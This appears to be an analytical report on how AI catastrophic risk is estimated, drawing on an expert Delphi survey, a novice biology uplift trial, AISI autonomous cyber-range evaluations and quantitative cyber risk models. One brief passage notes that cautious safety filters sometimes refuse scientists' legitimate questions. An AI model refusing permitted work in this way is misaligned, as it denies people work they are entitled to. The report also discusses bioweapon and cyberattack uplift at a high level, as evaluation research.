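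As a result, an attack that killed 500,000 people would rank as severe if it did no other damage, while fraud costing $100 billion would rank as catastrophic. The agency's figure is a crude way to value mass death because it reflects what people in a rich country will pay for small reductions in risk. But a value ten times lower would still leave the two thresholds 13-fold apart. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors may not be equivalent, and give authoritarian lock-in as an example of a harm that may belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths.

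The financial scale also has a gap, because severe losses end at $10 billion and catastrophic ones begin at $100 billion. The catastrophic level originally began at $10 billion, but some risks already cause more damage than that every year, so the team raised the threshold after trying out the survey on six people. They left the severe level as it was. A sixth level would have filled the gap but made a long survey harder. An expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to round it up or down, and rounding up increased the estimated probability of catastrophe.

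The scale's words and numbers also describe different sizes of disaster. The description for losses of $100 billion or more begins with "economic collapse", but $100 billion is only about 0.1% of the world's annual economic output. An expert who went by the words would probably give a lower probability than one who went by the number.

The scale also has no rule for whether to add up losses over time. A steady harm of $20 billion a year reaches $100 billion in five years without any single disaster. One expert wrote that it would be hard to keep the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year, even with mitigations. That cost could count as catastrophic or only severe, depending on whether the expert adds up the years.

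Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". But the experts gave one probability for reaching the top level in any of the ten types of harm, so we can't tell how much of it they assigned to mass death. They might have put the chance of a million deaths alone much lower than one in five.

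### What 18 risks at 10% add up to

Suppose that each of the 18 risks had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and that they were independent, so that one happening made the others no more or less likely. The chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.9 to the 18th power, or about 15%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%.

That figure is not a finding of the study, because the 18 categories are not independent. If someone used AI to make a biological weapon, the attack could fall under both the dangerous capabilities category and the one for weapons and cyberattacks. Other categories are causes of harm more than separate harms. Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that competition is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a race between companies led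 to the release of a model that criminals used in a huge cyberattack, that one disaster could count under at least three categories.

Overlap between categories can greatly affect the chance of at least one catastrophe. If the 18 categories amounted to five independent dangers at 10% each, that chance would be 41%. In the extreme case, where every catastrophe in the other categories also counted as one in the most likely category, dangerous capabilities, it would be 21.5%, the figure for that category alone. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel for a combined probability, and in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) they advise against calculating one from the separate figures.

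Even if the risk categories overlap, anyone who accepts the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities must put the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 at about one in five or higher, since the other categories can only add to it. Overlap also doesn't change the average number of categories that reach the top level, which is 1.8 for 18 risks at 10% each. That average could come from one disaster that counts in many categories or from several separate disasters. The study defines "catastrophe" broadly enough to include a $100 billion loss in which nobody dies.

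### Belief and frequency

Nobody can yet check the panel's figures against what happens, the way anyone can check a weather service's 20% chance of rain by seeing whether it rains on about a fifth of such days. Saeri and colleagues describe them as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". How much weight the figures deserve depends largely on who the experts were and how they understood the question.

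People who already worry about AI are probably more likely to specialise in its risks and to volunteer for such a survey. Letting experts rate only their own subjects may add to this selection effect, because people tend to choose subjects that they think matter. Different groups also rated different risks, so a difference between two risks' ratings may partly reflect who rated them. Of the experts who gave their region, 79% were in Europe or North America.

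A separate question, put to all 272 experts whatever their speciality, gives a partial check on the severity ratings. Each expert could choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%, which broadly fits the severity ratings. But relying too heavily on AI came eighth on this question and 20th by severity. The severity ranking may miss something experts care about, or the wider group may worry more about risks it knows less well.

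Saeri and colleagues also note that their experts had no track record as forecasters. Earlier research has found that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, who have proved unusually accurate at predicting events. Superforecasters could still be wrong about AI, since most of their successes came on questions that resolved within a few years and had more precedents.

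The best-known comparison between the two groups is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Participants forecast various disasters and tried to persuade one another. Saeri and colleagues cite its estimate of a roughly 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century, which was the median among the tournament's AI specialists. The median superforecaster gave about 0.4%.

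A person could consistently believe both the tournament experts' figure of 3% for the whole century and the Delphi panel's figure of more than 20% for five years, because the questions were different. The tournament asked about the death of everyone, whereas the Delphi study's threshold was a million deaths, or about one person in 8,000, and its panel could also count financial and political harm. The tournament also asked about disasters by 2030 that killed at least 800 million people, for which Saeri and colleagues quote answers of 0.01% to 0.35%. Even this threshold is 800 times higher than the Delphi study's, so the comparison cannot show which group was better calibrated.

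Newer forecasts suggest that experts and superforecasters agree more about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises a survey from May and June 2026 in which both groups thought AI was more likely than not to cause a major harmful event by 2050. The survey covers a period about five times as long as the Delphi study's, so it does not confirm the panel's figures for 2030.

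It is also hard to decide which harms to blame on AI. Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026) announced the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk and not only AI. He suggested that if they would barely change, AI may not have increased the dangers, and people may associate it with them only because they now use it almost everywhere. A copy of the discussion shows no reply, and a copy of the version on LessWrong, a related forum, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, lists no comments.

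A member of the panel had raised much the same problem during the study, asking whether "harm" meant all the harm from a system or only the difference from a world without AI. The expert's example was a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate kidney function for certain groups, whose members are then less likely to receive a transplant and more likely to die waiting. But the alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients could not get, so how large the formula's harm looks depends on what it replaces.

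Experts may have counted different things, which is probably the most serious objection to using the figures as estimates of the danger that AI adds. Cybercrime would do a great deal of damage by 2030 even without AI. Two experts who agreed about its future could give very different answers if one counted every attack in which criminals used AI and the other counted only the extra damage AI caused. The objection has less force for risks that come from AI systems themselves, such as misalignment, because those risks would not exist without AI.

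Despite the caveats, Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, citing US agencies' guidelines for dams. The argument is strong if the catastrophe is a million deaths, because even a 1% chance of that would be alarming, so the conclusion would hold even if the panel's estimate were ten times too high. The argument is much weaker for a loss of $100 billion spread across the world economy, and the panel's figures combine the two.

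### Who should deal with the risks

On a scale from 1 to 5, the panel rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. Developers of general-purpose AI received median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. The group made up of governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. The most vulnerable groups were AI users and people affected by AI decisions without using the AI themselves, with median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. These non-users mostly received only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Of the 14 economic sectors in the survey, the experts considered information, national security and finance the most exposed.

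Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of the answers fell within one point of the median and enough fell exactly on it. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings that a group was extremely vulnerable, but on only 14% of the ratings that a group was moderately vulnerable.

One panel member who opposed putting most of the responsibility on developers compared them to knife manufacturers. If the law blamed manufacturers for stabbings, the panel member argued, they would make blunt knives, and determined criminals would use clubs. The strength of this argument depends largely on whether developers can block harmful uses without spoiling legitimate ones. Saeri and colleagues reply in effect that one model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard in the model can reduce several risks, while an individual user can do little about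 any of them.

Better data could settle some disagreements about who is vulnerable, but responsibility is partly a moral question. The survey's definition of responsibility also combined whether a group ought to act, whether it is able to, and whether it helps cause the harm, so a high score does not show which of these an expert had in mind. Few of the people judged most responsible took part. Among the 227 experts who named their type of employer, nine worked for a leading AI company and 12 for a government.

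On MIT's project website, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough and that AI needs enforceable rules. The ratings alone do not establish this, so the paper also argues from the kind of market failure that Bengio and colleagues describe.

The team next plans to examine public documents from influential AI developers and other large companies to see whether the companies' responses are proportionate to the experts' concern. Such documents mainly show what companies have promised.

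## A laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices in biology

That panel's experts answered in late 2025, before anyone had published a large test of how much AI helps a person in a laboratory. Researchers can measure this with an uplift study, in which they randomly split people into two groups, give both the same task and internet access, and let only one use AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial with 153 people. Earlier public studies had mostly tested written planning, and the few in laboratories were short or involved ten people or fewer. Most of the team worked at Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, was one of the funders and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

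### How the trial worked

The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half came from biological fields, so "novice" means someone new to laboratory work who may know some biology. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group.

The trial randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests. The internet-only group could search the web, read forums and watch videos, but the organisers blocked AI tools on these participants' devices. Both groups worked for 156 hours, in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

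Together, the five tasks modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. Three of them covered the core steps of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants knew the goal of each task but had to work out the method and choose the supplies themselves.

The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team registered its main measure, completion of the core sequence, before the trial began, so it could not later switch to one that gave a better result. It lowered one success threshold after the study, but before anyone had seen the results by group.

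### Nine completions

Nine people completed the core sequence, far fewer than anyone had expected.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| What the team assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What specialists and superforecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

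Nine completions provide little evidence about whether AI helps. If AI makes no difference, each completion is about equally likely to come from either group, because the groups are almost the same size. If AI doubles the success rate, each completion has about a two-in-three chance of coming from the AI group. The last column below gives the approximate chance that exactly four of the nine would come from the AI group.

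| True effect of AI on the success rate | Chance that a given completion comes from the AI group | Chance of the observed split |
|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 34% | 21% |
| None | 50% | 24% |
| Doubles it | 67% | 10% |
| Triples it | 75% | 4% |

The result favors no effect over a doubling by only about 2.4 to 1. Someone who considered only those two possibilities, and initially thought them equally likely, should still give the doubling a 29% chance after seeing the result.

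If the planning assumptions had been right, about 31 people would have finished with AI and 14 without, enough to detect a difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the rates the team observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

The trial is more informative about large gains in percentage points. The AI group did 1.4 points worse, with a rough 95% interval from 10 points worse to 7 points better. The forecasters had predicted a gain of 15 points, so the trial is good evidence against a gain that large, though it cannot rule out a doubling from a low base.

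### Signs of a smaller effect

Completing the whole core sequence is a demanding test, and it doesn't count partial progress. On the cell-growing task alone, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. That difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is significant when the analysis includes only the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but the team tested several tasks, and one of them could easily produce a result this strong by chance.

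After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model, which combines the evidence from all five tasks and gives a probability for each possible size of effect. It estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. If 20% of people would pass a task without AI, about 28% would pass with it. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper end matches the earlier interval's by coincidence), and the model gives an 85.5% chance that AI helps.

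This average is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but it depends heavily on the tasks that many people completed. If AI helps more with growing cells than with assembling DNA, the average will overstate how much it helps with assembling DNA, the harder task.

The team divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was also ahead at 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's own summary, gives 16 of 17. Both counts are weaker evidence than they look, because a group that is ahead at one step will tend to be ahead at the next. Still, they suggest that AI helped people get started and make progress, even if few of them finished.

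### Why written tests gave a different answer

Many experts expected a clear benefit in the laboratory because models had done so well on written tests. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in a post for METR (2026), which tests AI models, that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The AI group could use o3 from the first day.

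Those questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% without human help. Novices who used AI scored 28% in a study by Scale Labs, the research division of Scale AI, and they consistently beat novices with only the internet on written biology tasks.

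The novices did better than the experts but only about half as well as the latest models did alone. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the models, but it suggests that people can fail to get much of the information a model could give them, even without lab work. One reason, Hong and colleagues suggest, is that experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. People in the laboratory trial who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

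Practical skill is the other common explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI users' opinion of how much AI had helped also fell, while people in the internet-only group grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

These two explanations have different implications for the future, because a better model can correct bad advice but may do less to make up for poor manual skills. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tried to separate the two in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026) by reviewing the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks.

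They looked at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right components before doing any laboratory work, a step that could be done entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the right ones. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong components, and another four used an unsuitable method. The remaining 29 had a plan that could work, and 12 of them succeeded.

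The success rate for the manual part could therefore be as high as 41%, compared with 21% when all 56 are assumed to have started with a sound plan. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people with bad plans might have failed in the laboratory anyway. Even so, lack of practical skill was a smaller obstacle in this task than the first analysis suggested, and bad advice was a larger one. The researchers also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better.

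Current models still have weaknesses in laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five of them the records from 20 real research decisions and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the knowledge they needed, but a novice would rarely know which hint to give. The paper is a company's own preprint, and the test questions come from drug discovery and genomics, where choosing the next experiment may be harder than following an established procedure. *LabBench* also tests models by themselves, so it doesn't measure how much they help a person. The same is true of OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, a set of 100 tasks on interpreting raw laboratory data.

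### From the laboratory to a severe attack

The trial measured how often participants completed a set of laboratory tasks, not how many people an attack would kill. It therefore bears on severity only through the chance that someone gets far enough to cause harm, and three further steps separate the trial's result from that chance.

The trial tested novices, so it cannot show whether AI would help trained biologists more or less. Experts need less help, but they can make better use of it because they can spot wrong answers and ask sharper questions. Righetti expects studies of experts to be much harder to run, since researchers would have to recruit whole teams of specialists and decide what counts as success in work nobody has done before.

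The trial also covered only part of what an attacker would have to do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and supplies, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain both without attracting attention. The organisers also kept the tasks separate and simplified some of them. Hong and colleagues warn that the results do not show that anyone could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project alone. An attacker would also have to turn the product into a weapon, which the trial did not test.

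Small advantages could compound over a long pathway. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of five separate stages, the overall chance would rise more than fivefold. But the trial offers little sign of this. For the three core tasks together, the Bayesian model estimates that AI multiplied the chance of success by only 1.32. The danger also depends on how many people try, since a one-in-a-million chance would still be very small after a fivefold increase.

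The last difference is in the models. Most of the trial took place before GPT-5 existed, and participants could use it only for about the final two weeks. They had started with models from the Claude 4 series, and the results came out in February 2026, the same month as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Version numbers don't measure skill in biology, but the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the older models' advice suggest that the change was important for this kind of work.

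### Reassurance or an outdated lower bound

The trial can be read as reassuring. The 77 people with AI had a well-equipped laboratory, paid time to practise and models with the safety classifiers off, yet 73 of them failed to complete the core sequence. Specialists had forecast that AI would help, but this group did no better than people using the internet. Righetti reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk as a result, which seems right for novices using mid-2025 models.

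On the other reading, the result is a minimum that newer models have probably passed. Participants had little practice with AI, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and nobody had built special tools for them. Better models and more skilled users would presumably raise the uplift. Hong and colleagues say the trial may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from the most advanced AI.

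Calling the result a lower bound is too strong, because the trial may overstate how often a real attacker would succeed, since that person would have to get past the safeguards and find equipment and supplies. Calling it outdated is much easier to justify. By late 2026 the result was weak evidence of how much current models help, but it was still a useful record of what novices can do with only the internet, which specialists had disagreed about widely before the trial.

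### How developers decide without an answer

Developers had to decide how to protect their models without waiting for the trial. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports several biological tests. After these tests, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of help that calls for stricter protections, known as ASL-3, so it released the model with them. OpenAI and Google made similar decisions that year.

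The models that participants later used in the trial included Opus 4, one of the models behind these decisions. The trial does not show that Anthropic was wrong to be cautious, since it cannot rule out a doubling either. A cautious company will sometimes refuse legitimate questions from scientists, but it can correct that mistake by relaxing a filter.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background (such as an undergraduate science degree) make or obtain a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and then use it. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new kinds of weapon. A model reaches it if the model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have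 to recruit.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1. The company assumed that Opus 5 did because it was more capable than earlier models that the company had already chosen to treat as passing.

Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 to be below the CB-2 threshold because it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's previous top model, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below it. But the company's models seem to be getting closer to the threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic called the same decision about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached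 its verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", according to its *System Card* (2026) for that model. The closest decisions are now about experts, whom the laboratory trial did not study.

More trials would help, but they are slow. Righetti's team needed four people for more than a year, and four new leading models came out while the participants were working. Money is less of an obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million and Righetti estimates that one prominent set of written biology questions cost $2.9 million. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether people are still interpreting the results of the quicker written tests correctly. This would suit models whose safeguards a developer can tighten after release, but it would not work for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

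Developers may also have less reason to pay for trials once they have put safeguards in place. Anthropic writes that whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less when the necessary protections already exist, and that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the state of the art. This is a sensible way for a company to spend its testing budget, but the public may never learn how much the models the company treats as dangerous help a novice.

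## From cyber tests to an estimate of damage

Cyberattacks suit this kind of measurement better than biological weapons do. Testers can let an AI model attack a simulated network without endangering anyone, criminals attack real networks all the time, and most of the damage is financial. Researchers have therefore been able to use a test score to estimate the expected annual loss from one risk, although several steps in the estimate still depend on judgement.

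### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "cyber ranges", which are simulated small company networks, to test whether AI models can carry out a whole attack on their own. One of its two ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described Anthropic's new model as a step up from earlier ones, with a significant improvement on multi-step simulations. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first to finish the second range, in 3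 of 10.

With only ten attempts per version, the difference could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded in total, the later version would still get six or more of those nine successes about 18% of the time. The second range is better evidence that the model had improved.

The simulation leaves out much of what makes a real attack hard. The networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and nothing happened if the model set off an alert. In the May tests, the model started inside the network, so it did not have to break in. A real company might notice the attack at the fifth step and disconnect the machine. The 6 in 10 success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model would succeed against a company.

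Even if this score overstates how well the model would do in the real world, it may understate the model's ability. AISI limited how much text the model could process in each attempt, and thinks performance would probably have kept improving with a higher limit.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from 2025, in which a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. We cannot calculate a success rate from this case, because nobody knows how many similar attempts failed. AISI acknowledges that its results do not show how well the abilities it measured would carry over to defended systems, and it is adding active defences to its tests.

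### A trend that outgrew its test

AISI also has a larger set of narrower tasks, which it uses to measure a model's 80% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes on these tasks.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. Over one year, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. As of May, AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

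The February estimate does not depend on any one model. Leaving out a single model moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The tasks are a bigger problem. Only six take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the set cannot be used to measure how much longer a task the model could complete. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

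AISI keeps scores within the measurable range by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text). This makes old and new models comparable. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them.

Even a perfect measurement of task length would not be enough to estimate damage. If models could handle tasks twice as long, losses from cybercrime might barely change, or they might increase tenfold because the models could now complete the step that used to stop most attackers.

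### What "High" and "Critical" leave open

Developers mostly deal with this gap by defining risk levels in words. Jackson and colleagues reproduce the definitions in OpenAI's frontier safety framework, which has two levels for cyber risk. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice.

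A model is "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model about seven months later, on 1 September, as it explains in *Path to Astra*. This is a fast move through the company's own scale, but it is not a reliable measure of how quickly the models' abilities grew. OpenAI applied the High level to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution, so the model may not have fully met the definition, and the true time between reaching the two levels could be shorter than seven months. It could also be longer if an earlier model had met the High definition unnoticed.

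The definitions capture real differences in ability, such as whether a person has to help and how well protected the target is. But they don't specify the number of attackers, the success rate or the amount of damage. "Many" critical systems could mean five or 5,000. A move from High to Critical therefore doesn't show whether expected losses doubled or grew a hundredfold, and neither label implies that losses have happened.

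Some companies set numerical thresholds. Magic, which develops AI for programming, has one for models that make it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find new flaws or break critical infrastructure. That is easier to check than "meaningful uplift", but it measures the cost of an attack, not the damage. The US Federal Aviation Administration goes further by requiring that failures which would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely occur less than once per billion flight hours. An engineer can compare a design with that limit, but a developer could not compare a model with "Critical" in the same way, because the term does not specify how much harm is too much.

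### Six steps to an annual loss

A team led by the research organisation SaferAI has tried to supply the missing numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. It builds a risk model for each kind, which is a calculation that estimates the effects of an AI model.

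The method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Types of attacker, target and attack can combine in about 560 ways. The team kept nine combinations, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. It favoured those that were realistic, historically common and likely to become worse with AI.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The team then divides the chance of success among the stages of the attack, using a standard public catalogue of attackers' tactics.
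3. Estimate a baseline, meaning the risk if attackers got no useful help from AI. The figures come from past attacks, published statistics and reviews by security specialists.
4. Choose test results that can stand in for AI's abilities. The team used Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws.
5. Estimate how AI changes each factor. Experts receive a benchmark task and answer a question of the form: if this is the hardest task that an AI model can solve, what would the chance of success be?
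6. Combine the answers. A computer picks a plausible value for every factor from one expert's ranges, multiplies them, and repeats this many times with different values and experts. This procedure, a Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range of possible annual losses as well as an average.

The team checked the third step by secretly changing three of the 12 probabilities in a risk model before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is reassuring about large errors, but the check involved only one reviewer and one risk model, and he might not have noticed smaller changes.

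The estimate of damage depends most on the fifth step, because no data connect a benchmark score to a number of successful crimes. The team invited 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Using a variant of the Delphi method, they gave two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between, for one scenario: ransomware attacks on small companies. This one scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and a written reason.

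Doing the same for nine scenarios would have taken too long, so the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five security experts with different backgrounds. The comparison across all nine scenarios relies on these simulated experts. A human specialist checked their answers for implausible values.

### An invented example

The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. All the numbers in this table are invented.

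| | Criminal groups | Attempts per group each year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 10 | 2% | $1 million | $20 million |
| With AI | 100 | 15 | 3% | $1 million | $45 million |
| With more capable AI | 100 | 15 | 6% | $1 million | $90 million |

In the first row, 100 groups make 1,000 attempts, 20 of them succeed, and the loss is $20 million. In the second row, the loss is $45 million, but AI is responsible for only $25 million of it, because the criminals would have caused the other $20 million anyway. Saeri and colleagues' expert panel had no such baseline for the harm that would have happened without AI.

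The calculation multiplies its inputs, so a 10% increase in any of them raises the loss by 10%, and the input that changes by the largest factor matters most. Between the first and second rows, attempts and the chance of success each rise by half, so they contribute equally. Between the first and third, attempts rise by half but the chance of success triples. The chance of success then accounts for 73% of the increase if credit is divided on a logarithmic scale, as Murray and colleagues do in their risk models.

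One input may cause most of the change in the estimate while another causes most of the uncertainty. Suppose there could be anywhere from 50 to 500 criminal groups. With the other values from the third row, the annual loss could be anywhere from $45 million to $450 million. Better tests of AI would not narrow that range, because they don't measure how many groups there are.

Small errors in the estimates for each stage of an attack also compound in the estimate of its overall chance of success. If an attack has five stages and each succeeds 46% of the time once the previous one has succeeded, the whole attack succeeds about 2% of the time. If each stage succeeds 57% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 6% of the time. An expert whose estimates were 11 percentage points too low at every stage would therefore underestimate the loss by a factor of about three, although each estimate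 might look reasonable on its own.

An average loss can also hide rare disasters. Murray and colleagues' method represents uncertainty about the average but not the full variation between attacks, so they expect it to underestimate risks dominated by such disasters. They recommend modeling those separately.

### What the nine risk models found

Murray and colleagues estimated that in seven of the nine scenarios, attackers with the best AI available in late 2025 would cause a larger expected loss than attackers without it. The estimates were even higher for a hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. The team deliberately chose scenarios in which it expected AI to help, so the seven-out-of-nine result can't be generalized to all cybercrime.

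In the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected loss fell. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That is plausible, but part of the fall came from the method. The baseline ranges often included a small chance of very high values, while the simulated experts tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges. Removing those values lowers the average even if nothing else changes.

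Amateur phishing had the largest estimated increase with the AI of late 2025. The simulated experts pointed out that AI could already help criminals write personalised emails and collect information about their targets. But neither benchmark tests how well AI deceives people, so this estimate has an especially weak connection to a test result.

In some scenarios, the increase came mainly from AI attracting more attackers, and in others from AI making attacks more likely to succeed or successful attacks more damaging. The number of attempts per attacker was never the biggest factor, partly because more attempts also bring a greater risk of arrest. A developer that looked only at whether AI makes an attack more likely to succeed would miss much of the estimated change.

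The human and simulated experts can be compared only on ransomware attacks against small companies. Their probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. If the humans were right, the simulated experts' results for the other scenarios may also be too low.

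The human experts' estimates had problems too. One expert's value for a factor with AI was only a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, however hard. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. This disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, so the estimates are least certain for the AI systems that would probably do the most damage.

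The team assumed that attackers could use all of an AI model's dangerous abilities, either because they had bypassed its safeguards or because they used a model that anyone can download and modify. This overstates the danger from a well-protected model, but a developer could adapt the calculation to estimate how much its safeguards reduce the loss.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. They present the results to illustrate what such risk models could offer once the models improve.

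### Scenario models and Bayesian networks

The other main proposal comes from Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, who want to use Bayesian networks to set thresholds for unacceptable cyber risk. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain quantities affect the probabilities of others. For instance, arrows might run from "AI can write convincing messages" and "the company trains its staff" to "an employee is deceived". Each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of the factors that affect it.

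The main attraction is that an analyst can update the whole network when new evidence arrives. Take the invented example again, with 100 groups making 15 attempts each. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new AI model helps these criminals. Attempts succeed 6% of the time if it does and 2% if it doesn't. The average is 4%, so the expected loss is $60 million.

Suppose a trial then finds that the AI model helps people with a similar task, and that such a trial gives a positive result 80% of the time if the model helps criminals and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The chance that the model helps criminals rises from 50% to 80%, the average chance of success becomes 5.2%, and the expected loss rises to $78 million. If the trial had found no benefit, the expected loss would have fallen to $42 million. Fixing the rule for updating the estimate before the result comes in makes it harder to explain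 away an unwelcome finding.

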